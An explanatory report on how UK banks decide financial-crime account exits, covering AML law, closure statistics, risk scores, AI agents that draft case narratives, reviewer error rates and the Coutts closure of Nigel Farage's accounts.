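# Human review of bank account closures driven by financial crime risk

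## What a financial crime exit is and who decides it

A financial crime exit is a bank's decision to end its relationship with a customer because it judges the risk of money laundering, fraud or a related offence too high, or because it cannot complete the checks that anti-money-laundering (AML) law requires. The bank usually closes all the customer's accounts. Bankers also call this offboarding, while critics call it debanking, a word that often implies an improper reason and that became common in Britain in 2023, after the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's accounts. Software does much of the work leading up to an exit, and AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out a task in several steps) increasingly gather the evidence and draft the recommendation. This raises the questions of whether a person actually makes the decision and whether the customer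 can contest it.

In an invented but typical case, the owner of a small café gets a letter from the bank that has held the business account for six years. The account will close in two months, and the letter gives no reason. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, regularly hears about such letters. Its *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), a review of account access and closures, gives closure with no reason, or an unclear one, as an example of what customers contact it about. Some businesses get less warning. In the Treasury Committee's *New de-banking figures show more than 140,000 business accounts closed* (2024), Harriett Baldwin, the MP who chaired the committee, called lenders' readiness to close business accounts "with little or no notice" startling.

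### The duties behind the letter

The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require banks to report suspicions and to carry out customer due diligence, which means identifying the customer, understanding the purpose of the account and monitoring its use. Higher-risk customers, such as holders of prominent public office, undergo enhanced due diligence, which includes questions about where their money comes from. Banks sort customers using a risk score, calculated from customer data and transactions, that rates how likely each customer is to be involved in financial crime.

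When a bank suspects money laundering, it must send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the National Crime Agency (NCA). To go ahead with a transaction it suspects, the bank must first ask the NCA for a defence against a money laundering charge. The NCA has seven days to answer. If it refuses, the bank must hold the money for 31 days, which a court can extend to 186.

A bank that cannot complete due diligence must not continue the relationship, so a missing document can force an exit, but a suspicion does not have to. The FCA says a bank will close an account it suspects is being used for crime, but may also keep it open once it has met its reporting duties. Filing a SAR therefore does not by itself require an exit, and an exit can happen without one. The café owner cannot tell from the letter whether the bank reported anything, and the offence of tipping off limits what staff may say if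 the owner rings to ask.

### Refusing, restricting, suspending and exiting

People who have lost the use of an account tend to say that the bank "closed" it. Often it did something less final.

| Action | Effect on the customer | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an application | No account opens | Apply again or elsewhere; complain as a would-be customer |
| Restricting an account | Some functions stop, such as a card or outgoing payments | The bank lifts the limit |
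| Suspending (freezing) an account | All use stops, but the account still exists | The bank must end the suspension as soon as practicable once its reasons no longer apply |
| Exiting the customer | The relationship ends and the accounts close | The bank withdraws the notice or reopens the account, or the Financial Ombudsman Service directs it to reopen |

A recent case shows how refusing an applicant differs from an exit. *UK Defence Start-ups Are Being Denied Banking Services Under ESG Rules* (Singh, 2026) describes Eyebrook Technologies, a counter-drone company that applied to Barclays and was refused after six weeks "due to the nature of your business". Several other banks also turned it down. The refusals did real damage to a company with £700,000 of funding and nowhere to put it, but Eyebrook, unlike the café, had no payroll or direct debits running through an account it stood to lose.

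For the same reason, an exit is only partly reversible. The Financial Ombudsman Service, the free body that decides complaints by consumers, small businesses and small charities against financial firms, can have the account reopened. Its *Bank account closures* also lists the harm that may have happened by then, which includes missed standing orders, late-payment fees, a damaged reputation and a mark on the customer's credit file. Money can compensate for some of this harm but does not restore a supplier's confidence.

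### From score to closure

The path to an exit usually starts with monitoring software. Suppose the café told its bank to expect £15,000 a month in card takings, and one week £40,000 arrives from strangers and leaves the same day. The software raises an alert, and the café's risk score may rise too, before anyone at the bank has looked at the payments.

An analyst then investigates. The analyst reads the statements, compares them with what the bank knows about the business, and may ask the owner for invoices. Many alerts presumably end here, with a dull explanation such as the sale of a van. If the analyst does suspect money laundering, an internal report goes to the bank's nominated officer, usually its money laundering reporting officer, who decides whether to send a SAR to the NCA. This stage does seem to filter. In figures that the FCA released under freedom of information law, staff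 at banks and building societies made 1,684,712 internal reports in 2024/25, and the firms disclosed 620,872 to the NCA, about 37%. (The match is rough, since a firm may combine several internal reports or send one on in the following year.)

Firms sometimes restrict an account before they fully investigate it. Some payments firms told the FCA that they relied on automated monitoring and froze accounts when it flagged suspicious transactions. In fieldwork at newer "challenger" banks in the winter of 2020/21, the FCA found that banks had restricted accounts before a full investigation and then frozen them until it ended, sometimes after a long delay. For those customers, the first consequential step was automated, or nearly so, and a person became involved afterwards.

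An analyst or, increasingly, an AI agent then drafts the exit recommendation, and someone has to accept or reject it. In a routine case that may be another analyst or a team manager. The case of a large or awkward customer may go to a committee that includes compliance staff and the managers who look after the account. Banks decide for themselves who makes the decision. Under the AML duties, a nominated officer handles the suspicion report, but in the FCA's account of the AML and payments rules no comparable person has to make the exit decision. Senior managers are responsible for the bank's systems as a whole, but that does not mean they read individual files such as the café's.

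How much deliberation happens at this point is disputed. UK Finance, the banking trade body, told reporters that banks close accounts "only after extensive review and investigation" (GB News, *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*). Baldwin thought banks might be deciding informally to close the accounts of businesses outside their "risk appetite", the amount of risk they are willing to carry, because only three banks recorded this as a reason for closures. UK Finance gave no figures to support its statement, and a missing category in a bank's records is weak evidence of what its staff did.

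Once the decision is confirmed, operations staff send the customer notice. The long-standing minimum is two months, though banks can give less or none in limited circumstances such as suspected fraud. In June 2025 the government legislated to require 90 days' notice and a sufficiently specific explanation, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Bank Services* (2025). Those rules took effect on 28 April 2026. On the closing date the bank shuts the account and returns the balance, unless a suspicion requires it to seek the NCA's consent first.

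The account owner is the last to act, and can complain first to the bank's own complaints team, which has eight weeks to respond, and then to the Ombudsman. The account may already be closed by then.

### The legal starting point

The UK has no universal right to a bank account. A bank may end a customer relationship for legitimate commercial reasons if a valid contract term allows this and the bank follows the rules on notice. Firms typically weigh the risk a customer poses, the cost of controlling that risk, and the revenue they expect, so financial crime and commercial reasons for an exit can overlap. For example, a café that brings in a few hundred pounds a year in fees and sets off an alert every month may cost more to monitor than it earns the bank. The bank can describe closing that account as either a financial crime decision or a commercial one.

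The law places some limits on account closures. The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination against individual and business customers based on protected characteristics such as race, sex or religion. The Payment Accounts Regulations 2015 forbid banks and building societies from discriminating against consumers on a wider range of grounds, including lawful political views, but do not cover businesses. The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023, does not stop firms from withdrawing an account, but it requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including very small businesses, and to avoid foreseeable harm when they withdraw one.

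The FCA also discourages de-risking, the practice of dropping whole categories of customer instead of managing the risk of each one. It expects that AML requirements alone will rarely make it necessary to decline a business relationship. But it tells banks not to maintain a relationship if they cannot manage its money laundering risk effectively, and each bank judges what it can manage. A bank with weak controls can therefore have a sound regulatory reason to exit a customer whom a bank with stronger controls would keep.

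Basic bank accounts are the main exception to this freedom. They have no fees or overdraft, and the customer does not have to pass a credit check. The nine largest providers of personal current accounts must offer them to people legally resident in the UK who have no UK account or do not qualify for any other account, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes examples of good and poor practice* (2026). A bank must still refuse if opening the account would break fraud, AML or immigration law, and it may refuse someone whose behaviour towards its staff amounts to an offence.

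*UK banks commit to improving access to basic accounts* (MLex, 2026) reports that mystery shoppers sent by the FCA to the nine providers rated a third of their interactions "poor" or "very poor". Staff often failed to mention basic accounts at all, according to the FCA's *Banks told to improve access to basic accounts*, and the firms have since agreed to improvement plans. The right covers only personal accounts, so these improvements won't help the café. The owner might get a basic account for household bills but would still have nowhere to pay in the takings. Belgium, unlike the UK, extends its right to an account to businesses.

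### How many exits there are

For its 2023 review, the FCA collected data from 34 firms, which held over 90% of the market for current accounts at banks and building societies and included a sample of the largest payments firms. It published the range of the share of accounts closed for the middle half of firms, leaving out the quarter with the lowest shares and the quarter with the highest.

| Share of accounts closed, July 2022 to June 2023 (middle half of firms) | Personal | Business |
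|---|---|---|
| All firms | 0.2% to 3.4% | 1.0% to 6.9% |
| Banks and building societies | 0.1% to 2.6% | 0.5% to 5.3% |
| Payments firms | 2.4% to 44.9% | 5.4% to 20.5% |

Dormancy and financial crime concerns were by far the most common reasons, so these percentages include many accounts that nobody was using. Rates at payments firms are high partly because these firms do lighter checks at the start, and some ask for documents only after the account is open.

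The FCA gave no totals because it could not add the returns together. Some firms had counted customers and others accounts, and some zeros may have been blanks. The FCA excluded a few returns which implied that a firm had closed or suspended more than 100% of its accounts. It also did not weight the results by size, so a small payments company counts for as much as a high-street bank, and the 3.4% figure does not measure a customer's chance of losing an account.

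Newer figures count only the relationships that banks ended with financial crime as the principal driver, which banks report in an annual financial crime return. The latest total for banks and building societies is 473,556 exits in 2024/25, up 12% in a year; the same firms refused 1,076,895 relationships on financial crime grounds. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) gives 453,230 exits for the same year because it covers only the retail and wholesale bank portfolios. That series shows a tenfold rise from 45,091 in 2016/17, but the FCA warns that firms filed the first returns on a best-endeavours basis. The FCA does not routinely collect the total number of accounts that banks close for all reasons, so no newer figures replace the 2023 ranges.

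Suspected money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, probably make up a good part of the total. According to an AMLP Forum headline, an FCA review counted 238,396 suspected mule accounts closed in 2025. That figure is for accounts in a calendar year, so it isn't directly comparable with a total for relationships in a financial year.

The best count for small businesses comes from figures the Treasury Committee obtained from large lenders in early 2024. The Independent's *More than 140,000 businesses debanked by major lenders over past year* reports 141,620 closures among about 5.3 million accounts, or 2.7%. The numbers in *Over 140,000 SMEs ‘debanked’ by high street lenders* imply that Lloyds closed about 0.6% of its small-business accounts in a year, while HSBC ended about 3.6% of its small-business relationships by the end of October. Policy, dormant accounts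 and counting methods must explain much of this gap, since HSBC's customers are unlikely to have been six times as risky.

Staffing gives a rough check on whether people could be reviewing all these cases. Between 2019/20 and 2024/25, financial crime exits at banks and building societies rose by 85%, while their UK financial crime staff rose by 78%, to about 20,000 full-time posts. For each post, there were 24 exits a year, up from 23, along with about 84 internal suspicion reports and 54 refusals. On those averages, a person could look at every exit. The figures don't show whether anyone did, because many of these staff do other work and the FCA has not released a count of the recommendations that reviewers turned down.

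## How risk scores and AI agents produce an exit recommendation

The process of closing a customer's account usually starts with their risk score, which the bank uses to pick out customers for a possible exit. A person or a program then writes up the case before anyone at the bank can approve the exit. Banks keep their scoring formulas private, presumably so that criminals can't plan around them, and most of what outsiders know comes from regulators' manuals and banks' descriptions of their own systems. Much of this material is American or Asian, so British practice may differ in places.

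### What goes into a risk score

The inputs below are common ones, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Input | What tends to raise the score | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Payments to or from a country the bank rates as high-risk | The customer supports family there |
| Occupation or trade | More money than the job would suggest, or a business that takes a lot of cash | An inheritance; a busy restaurant |
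| Product | Services that move money abroad or accept large cash deposits | An importer pays its suppliers |
| Transaction pattern | Money that arrives and leaves the same day, or large round sums | The customer sold a car and bought another |
| Adverse media | News coverage that links the customer's name to crime | The article concerns someone else |
| Earlier SARs | The bank has reported the customer before | The earlier suspicion was mistaken |

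Older monitoring systems apply fixed rules to these inputs. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual US bank examiners use, describes one rule that flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000 and another that flags deposits of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting a sum to stay under that limit is a crime called structuring. A restaurant that deposits its weekly takings of $8,500 in cash every Friday matches the first rule even though it isn't structuring.

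Newer systems compare customers with their own past and with similar customers. The FFIEC warns that an account's history can mislead. A check-cashing business should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers, so large cash deposits are odd for that trade, even if they look normal for an account that has always received them.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the territory's banking regulator, describes several machine-learning systems at unnamed banks in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). One regional bank gives every customer a score from 0 to 1 and adjusts it continually. It also maps links between customers and the people they deal with, so a customer's score can rise because of somebody else's behaviour. A global bank's system uses earlier suspicious activity as an input, which is a reasonable predictor but partly circular. For example, a mistaken report in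 March makes a second review in June more likely, and the analyst in June then sees a customer with a record.

### From a high score to a proposed exit

The simplest trigger is a score threshold, above which the bank opens a review that may end in exit. HKMA gives unusually direct figures from a large bank that was looking for money mules and shell companies among its business customers. A machine-learning model moved 42% of customers from medium risk under the bank's older rules to high risk, though HKMA doesn't define the population behind that figure. The bank investigated 70% of the re-rated customers and exited 40%. HKMA doesn't make clear whether the 40% is a share of all the re-rated customers or only of those investigated, in which case the bank exited 28% of the re-rated group. It also doesn't report how many of the exited customers were mules, or whether the bank asked them to explain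 themselves first.

Some banks count SARs instead. Abrigo, a compliance software company, recommends in *De-risking SARs* a policy that lets a bank end the relationship after a set number of reports on the same customer. Burnett goes further in *Questions to ask for suspect client fraud*, which he wrote for bank compliance staff. He wants a written policy with criteria for mandatory closure that branch managers and lenders can't override. He points out that US examiners check whether a bank has procedures for "considering closing accounts as a result of continuous suspicious activity". That is a weaker duty than having to close them. Under a mandatory rule, the person who signs the exit has very little to decide, because the people who wrote the policy have already decided.

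US law lets banks choose what triggers an exit. According to the newspaper report *Why banks are suddenly closing down customer accounts* (2023), federal law gives little guidance on when a bank should act, and several SARs often lead to an exit, but not always.

### Repeated SARs and the October 2025 guidance

A customer's SAR count can rise without anything new happening. In 2000 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives SARs, suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Many banks came to treat this as a requirement. On FinCEN's timetable, a bank that spots a pattern on day 0 files its first SAR by day 30 and the next by day 150. If the pattern continues, further reports are due by days 240 and 330. A bank that exits customers after three SARs would therefore exit this customer after about eight months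 because of a single unexplained pattern.

*Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), which FinCEN and four banking regulators issued on 9 October, addresses part of this problem. It explains that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the reporting rule. Banks also don't have to conduct a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued, as long as their ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch it, though they can keep to the 90-day cycle if they wish. They don't have to document a decision not to file, and a short statement is usually enough if they do.

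The FAQ answer on cash should help some small businesses. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN And Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs On Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) describes how banks felt pressure to report any cash near the limit, and how repeated reports could create an expectation that the bank would end the relationship. The law firm thinks legitimate restaurants, convenience stores and hair stylists may have lost their accounts this way.

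The answers on repeat reviews and on documentation could help or hurt customers. A repeat review takes up the bank's time, but it also gives a person a chance to notice that the activity was harmless. If a bank stops recording why it cleared alerts, the next analyst or AI agent to read its files may see three SARs but no record of the two times a colleague looked and found nothing wrong. Crowell & Moring expects many institutions to keep documenting these decisions for their own protection.

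Whether repeated SARs should lead to exit is disputed. American Banker's *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that serial reporting let banks identify a risk, file the paperwork and keep the customer, sometimes because the customer was profitable. Its example is Jeffrey Epstein, whom major institutions kept as a customer for years despite well-known warning signs. The piece interprets the new guidance as making a SAR a trigger for action, and predicts that ordinary retail customers will be affected first. They earn the bank little, and a mule's account often contains little besides suspicious transfers, whereas a wealthy client's questionable payments can be mixed in with many legitimate ones.

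The Epstein example shows that filing reports can become a substitute for dealing with a customer. However, the piece goes well beyond FinCEN's guidance. FinCEN's answers do not discuss exits, and FinCEN states that they create no new supervisory expectations. The case against a fixed count of SARs also seems strong. A SAR records a suspicion that may rest on the lack of an explanation, and the number of SARs depends heavily on how long a pattern lasts and how often the bank chooses to file. eMarketer's *Banks must make de-risking processes more human to avoid reputational damage* cites a finding by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents larger US banks, that only 5% of SARs warranted follow-up from law enforcement. The other 95% may still have been right, since investigators have limited time, but the finding is a poor basis for treating a third report as proof. Several SARs are a good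 reason for someone to review the customer afresh and check whether the first report was right.

### Why some customers cost too much to keep

When a case is doubtful, cost can favour exit. Suppose the café from the previous section earns its bank £400 a year. Each year, enhanced due diligence takes an analyst four hours, and twelve alerts take half an hour each. At £45 an hour, those ten hours cost £450, so the bank loses £50 a year on a customer who may have done nothing wrong. These figures are invented, but Burnett argues that after multiple SARs, the cost and risk of keeping a real account very likely exceed any benefit to the bank.

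Possible penalties add to the imbalance. A bank that keeps a launderer may be punished, as may its compliance staff, while losing an innocent café costs it a few hundred pounds. The American Bankruptcy Institute quotes the Bank Policy Institute's explanation that "all their incentives are toward closing accounts". An American Banker opinion article on the rise in closures cites a former AML executive at a large bank for the view that asking customers for their side costs too much, and that losing a "minuscule" number of them is preferable to regulatory trouble. The article counters that a wrongly exited customer may never come back and may also complain to a regulator.

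Location can raise the cost of serving a whole group of customers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that in 2016 bank branches near the Mexican border filed two and a half times as many SARs on average as branches in other high-risk counties. In its survey, an estimated 80% of banks in the region had closed accounts because of money laundering risk, with a margin of error of 11 points. The survey is old and doesn't show how many of those closures were justified, but it does suggest how an honest business in a heavily monitored area can become expensive to serve because of where it is.

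Cheaper investigations could weaken this motive. If software halved the ten hours in the café example, the bank would make £175 a year on the account, before paying for the software. HKMA argues that AI offers an alternative to de-risking, because a bank that can tell the customers in a category apart has less reason to drop them all. But the same software also makes exits cheaper to prepare, and HKMA gives no figures showing that banks with better models keep more of their higher-risk customers.

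### What an AI agent adds

A scoring model produces a number, and an AI agent can then do much of the follow-up work that an analyst used to do. If the café's £40,000 week raised an alert, an agent might work through the case as follows.

1. It collects the records. FIS (2026), a banking technology company, is building an agent on Anthropic's Claude model that will gather the evidence from a bank's various systems as soon as a case opens. FIS says investigators now spend most of their time doing this by hand.
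2. It searches outside the bank, in company registers, sanctions lists and news coverage. In an example from FinTech Global's *AI agents move from pilot to workforce in bank compliance*, agents made by the firm Duna map a German manufacturer's Luxembourg holding company and dismiss a false sanctions match on one of its directors, all before an analyst opens the file.
3. It compares the activity with typologies, which are known patterns of laundering, and decides what is missing. Marco Argenti, chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, calls such choices "micro decisions" in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. One example is whether to ask for another document.
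4. It writes the narrative, an account of what happened and why it looks suspicious. UNC School of Law (2026) lists first drafts of SAR narratives among the uses of AI in compliance teaching material, and Oracle (2025) sells agents that write narratives to supplement the investigator's own analysis.
5. It proposes an outcome, such as closing the alert, asking the customer for invoices, filing a SAR or exiting the customer.

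The last step is the least well documented. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* describes agents handling investigations "from alert to case closure", with human oversight, but closing a case is different from closing an account. Credit Strategy's *How UK banks are deploying AI agents to automate money movement* describes agents that close clear false positives themselves and pass real risks to people. Wrongly closing an alert may let a launderer carry on but does not directly harm an innocent customer, whereas a wrong exit recommendation does if the reviewer accepts it.

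### Where errors enter

An agent can make a mistake at any of these steps, and an early one can look like an established fact to someone reading the summary.

Mistaken identity is the most obvious danger. Suppose the café owner has a common name, and a man with the same name went to prison for fraud in another city. A careful search checks the date of birth and address, but news reports often omit both. Old news can also mislead the agent. A report of an arrest can stay online for years, while the papers may never have reported that the charges were dropped, so the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a real article about the right person.

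Missing context is harder to fix by searching, because often only the customer has it. The £40,000 might be deposits for summer wedding catering, which the café paid straight on to a marquee company. Trew, writing in the American Bankers Association's journal, says banks typically ask follow-up questions and consider closure only if the customer's answer, or silence, leaves them concerned. But eMarketer concluded from customers' accounts to the New York Times in 2023 that banks were failing to take in relevant facts customers gave them.

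US banks sometimes treated SAR confidentiality as a reason not to ask customers about their transactions. In September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that it usually isn't one. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) lists questions about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds among the communications that would not typically reveal a SAR. The bank still may not disclose that a SAR exists. The UK's tipping-off offence has its own limits, but asking the customer matters there too, because an agent that works only from the bank's files and the internet cannot find out about the weddings.

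A fluent summary may also make weak evidence read like a pattern. For example, an agent might describe a sudden rise in income, a supplier that registered as a company only last year and a cousin's payment from abroad under the heading "indicators of layering" (moving money around to hide where it came from), though each is weak evidence by itself. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, told American Banker that every output of its model comes with its sources, and that the company trains the model to admit uncertainty instead of bluffing, though no AI system can guarantee zero errors. Links to sources help a reviewer check that the supplier did register last year, but they don't show what the agent left out or whether the three facts together are strong evidence. *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* (Karataev, 2026) argues that success in this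 work increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence.

Argenti said that with agents the same group of people could handle "five to ten times the cases", or do the work in less time. If a bank uses agents to handle more cases, each person makes many more judgements a day, with less time for each, on evidence they did not collect.

### Which banks use agents

Several banks have confirmed that they use agents in AML or due diligence work. Bank of Singapore (2025) has an agent that drafts reports on where a client's wealth came from. Staff upload the documents, the agent checks the client's claims against benchmarks such as typical salaries, and a relationship manager reviews the draft before sending it to an internal review team. The bank says the time to write a report fell from ten days to one hour. Its parent, OCBC (2026), has since introduced a broader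 system called HELIOS, which collects, verifies and assesses information about prospective wealthy customers. OCBC says its staff keep ultimate accountability for decisions. It plans to extend HELIOS to monitoring existing customers, which would bring the system much closer to exit decisions.

In the United States, First National Bank of Omaha says agents have halved the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money laundering alerts (Crosman 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the supplier, Nasdaq Verafin, specifies that the agents work on sanctions alerts and enhanced due diligence. Enhanced due diligence is probably the documented use most likely to contribute to an exit. Neither source reports whether the bank's conclusions became more accurate as well as faster. Goldman Sachs has also described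 its agents, through Argenti, but they work on trade accounting and client onboarding.

For other banks, the only evidence comes from vendors. FIS announced in May 2026 that BMO and Amalgamated Bank would be among the first to deploy its agent, with wider availability in the second half of the year. It said investigators would make every decision. FIS plans to judge the agent on cost per case, review time and the amount of low-value manual work, but its measures don't include wrong conclusions.

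The British evidence is thinner, as Credit Strategy describes agents at UK banks in general terms. Law360 (2025) reports that HSBC's head of financial crime has confirmed that the bank uses an AI system, developed with Google, which monitors 900 million transactions a month across 40 million accounts. That system scores and monitors customers, so its use is not evidence that HSBC uses an agent to write up cases.

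Neither these banks nor regulators describe an agent that recommends exits or carries them out. HKMA reported in June 2026 that banks were mostly using agents to summarise cases, sort alerts, draft narratives and speed up workflows, and that few had put autonomous agents into their core detection systems. The closest evidence on exits comes from the Hong Kong mule project, where generative AI summarised the warning signs in a process that ended with many exits, but HKMA does not say that the AI proposed them.

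Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes an agent that freezes accounts, but only as a hypothetical. In July 2026, Singapore's regulator published a paper with banks and technology companies on automatic safeguards for agents that act faster than people can intervene. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) summarises it. Drafting an exit recommendation is a small technical step from drafting an investigation report. Some banks may have taken that step without announcing it, but this is a guess for now.

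### How a good system produces mostly false flags

Even an accurate system flags far more innocent customers than guilty ones when few customers are guilty. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, and its system flags 80% of the launderers and 1% of everyone else. That gives 800 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 93% of the flagged customers are innocent.

Human reviewers then look at every flag. If they uphold 90% of the correct ones, there will be 720 justified exits. The share of wrong exits depends on how many false flags they clear.

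| False flags that reviewers clear | Innocent customers exited | Launderers exited | Share of exits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,995 | 720 | 87% |
| 95% | about 500 | 720 | 41% |
| 99% | about 100 | 720 | 12% |

"Wrong" here means the customer was not laundering money. A bank may still have had a lawful reason to close some of these customers' accounts, such as being unable to complete its checks.

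In the example of the invented bank, suppose reviewers would clear 95% of false flags after reading the evidence themselves, but only half after reading an agent's confident narrative. With the narrative, the bank would exit about 4,500 more innocent customers without catching any more launderers. A better scoring system would not make up for that. One global bank told HKMA that its AI had cut false positives by 60%. The same cut would leave the invented bank with 3,996 false flags. Reviewers who cleared half of those would still be wrong in 74% of exits, compared with 41% for reviewers who used the older system and cleared 95%.

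The result also depends on how common laundering is. If 10,000 of the million customers were launderers instead of 1,000, about 6% of exits would be wrong with careful review and 41% with careless review. So a bank that searches a group with many mules can reasonably exit a much larger share of the people it flags. An outsider can't tell which situation a real bank is in without knowing how many of its false flags reviewers clear. The New York Times reported in 2023 that US banks weren't tracking how often they got closures wrong.

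## The Coutts closure and what the FCA found about banks' reasons

Outsiders rarely see how people at a bank decide to drop a customer. The best-documented British exception is the case of Nigel Farage, the politician and broadcaster who led UKIP and then the Brexit Party. His private bank, Coutts, part of NatWest Group, decided in November 2022 to end its relationship with him. Farage later obtained the papers of the committee that considered his case, NatWest commissioned a law firm to review the decision, and the FCA looked for similar cases across the industry. Farage was still a Coutts customer when the law firm reported in September 2023, although people usually call the case a closure.

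### How Coutts decided to exit Farage

Coutts had reviewed Farage once before, in 2018, when an internal forum considered claims about his ties to Russia, found them unproven and kept him as a customer. In January 2022 staff found press reports about him comparing Black Lives Matter protesters to the Taliban. In April they found coverage of an MP's allegation that he had received £548,573 from the Russian state broadcaster RT in 2018. Both times, a triage meeting referred him to the NatWest wealth businesses' committee for reputational risk, which is the risk that serving a customer harms the bank's standing.

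The committee met on 17 November 2022. Much of what it read appears in Coutts' *Personal Data relating to Request TS5JVPQXVV*, 40 pages of extracts that the bank gave Farage in July 2023 after he used his legal right to request his data. The staff paper recommended keeping him, with an annual review. Staff had found that the RT figure was wrong and that nothing in his accounts looked like a Russia-related payment. He was polite to them, and the income he brought in was low but met the bank's criteria for keeping him. They also warned that he would very likely go public if Coutts dropped him.

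Some colleagues' comments on the paper were much harsher. One wrote that many people considered him "a disingenuous grifter". Another agreed with that description and suggested timing his exit to the end of his mortgage, on a long "glide-path" that would attract less criticism.

The committee rejected the staff recommendation. According to the minutes, it thought that keeping Farage as a customer was incompatible with Coutts's position as an inclusive organisation, given his publicly stated views. The minutes describe this as "not a political decision but one centred around inclusivity and Purpose" (Purpose is NatWest's statement of its corporate values). Coutts would end the relationship after his mortgage, which was due to end in July 2023, or sooner if a "flash point" made him a bigger risk.

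Farage repaid the mortgage early. On Friday 10 March 2023 an internal email announced a "commercial exit decision", and the one-line reply on Monday morning was "Noted and OK to proceed according to the previously approved exit plan."

### From the exit letters to the settlement

Coutts told Farage by telephone on 14 April 2023 that it was closing his accounts, and sent two letters the same day, one for his personal account and one for his business. He asked why on the call but did not get an adequate answer, and the letters gave no reasons. Travers Smith (2023), the law firm NatWest commissioned, found that staff had used the wrong template, the one for financial crime exits, which has no place for reasons. Coutts had correctly classed the exit as unrelated to financial crime, and its process for such exits was to give reasons.

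Farage objected by email on 19 April. About two weeks after the letters, a senior manager rang him to explain the decision, but Coutts didn't log his email as a complaint until August, which broke the FCA's complaints rules. Also in April, the chair of the Coutts committee asked a counterpart in NatWest's high-street business whether it would give Farage an account if he applied, and was told no. On 29 June, after Farage had posted a video about the exit, NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, had the group offer him one. A customer without his audience would probably not have got the answer changed this way.

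In early July Rose spoke to a BBC journalist, and on 4 July the BBC published an article that said the closure was for commercial reasons. Farage published the committee papers on 18 July. Rose apologised for the "deeply inappropriate comments" in them, as Morningstar's *NatWest CEO apologises to Nigel Farage after Coutts closure row* reported. On 25 July she acknowledged leaving the journalist with the impression that the decision was solely commercial, and then resigned. Travers Smith concluded that she had disclosed confidential customer information, but not account balances. It attributed the disclosure to honest mistakes about the law and about what Farage had already made public.

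NatWest announced the review on 28 July. Its chairman, Howard Davies, said the same day that he would not resign (Fortune, 2023). When the first findings came out in October, the bank admitted "serious failings" in how Coutts had treated Farage (The Irish Times, *NatWest admits to ‘serious failings’ over treatment of Nigel Farage*, 2023). Farage dismissed the review as a whitewash (UPI, 2023).

The dispute ended on 26 March 2025, when Farage and NatWest announced in a joint statement that they had settled on confidential terms and that the bank had apologised (BreakingNews.ie, *Farage and NatWest agree to settle debanking dispute*). *Nigel Farage agrees to settle debanking row with NatWest* (Moore, 2025) cites reports that the bank would pay an undisclosed sum and that Farage would drop his threat of legal action. As a result, no court has ruled on whether Coutts had proper grounds.

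### Commercial, reputational or political

The documents do not agree about why Coutts wanted Farage to go.

| Document | His commercial value | His reputation and views |
|---|---|---|
| Staff paper, November 2022 | Met the criteria for keeping him, though income would fall once he repaid the mortgage | A significant risk, but not a strong reason to exit |
| Committee minutes, November 2022 | Would no longer be a "criteria client" after the mortgage | Incompatible with an inclusive organisation |
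| Internal email, March 2023 | Below the commercial criteria "for some time" | Alleged Russian links, controversial statements and a possible return to politics all counted |
| Travers Smith, 2023 | Significantly loss-making, and the main reason | Supported the decision but did not drive it |

Travers Smith called the exit "predominantly a commercial decision". Coutts was spending more on the relationship than it earned from it, by a measure it applied to all its politically exposed or high-risk clients. The lawyers accepted that the committee had also considered how customers, staff and investors would see the bank if it kept a client known for his statements on race, gender, migration and the environment. But they thought Coutts would very probably have kept him if he had been profitable. They found no evidence that his support for Brexit or his party affiliations played a part.

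Farage read the same papers as proof that Coutts had targeted him "on personal and political grounds" (Jersey Evening Post's *Nigel Farage says Coutts document shows his account was shut* (2023)). He pointed out that they mentioned Brexit 86 times and Russia 144 times, and described his account as commercially viable. The word counts are weak evidence because press cuttings fill 24 of the 40 pages. His point about viability is stronger. The staff paper did describe him as worth keeping on commercial grounds, but according to the email four months later, he had failed the commercial test for some time.

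Travers Smith acknowledged that the evidence was "not entirely consistent". It relied partly on interviews with the people involved in the decision, and NatWest gave it unrestricted access. But NatWest was paying for the review, and the lawyers finished the first phase in eight weeks. The interviewees also had a strong incentive to recall the commercial reasons for the decision, because their chief executive had just lost her job over it. In the published summary, Travers Smith stated that the exit was not unlawful discrimination but did not set out its legal reasoning.

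The lawyers distinguished the decision to exit Farage from the process that brought him before the committee, and this distinction supports him more than their headline finding does. They found that the process began with press reports about his comments and his alleged Russian links, and that profitability was not a material factor at that stage. His views therefore led to the committee's review, but the committee probably decided to exit him because of his poor profitability.

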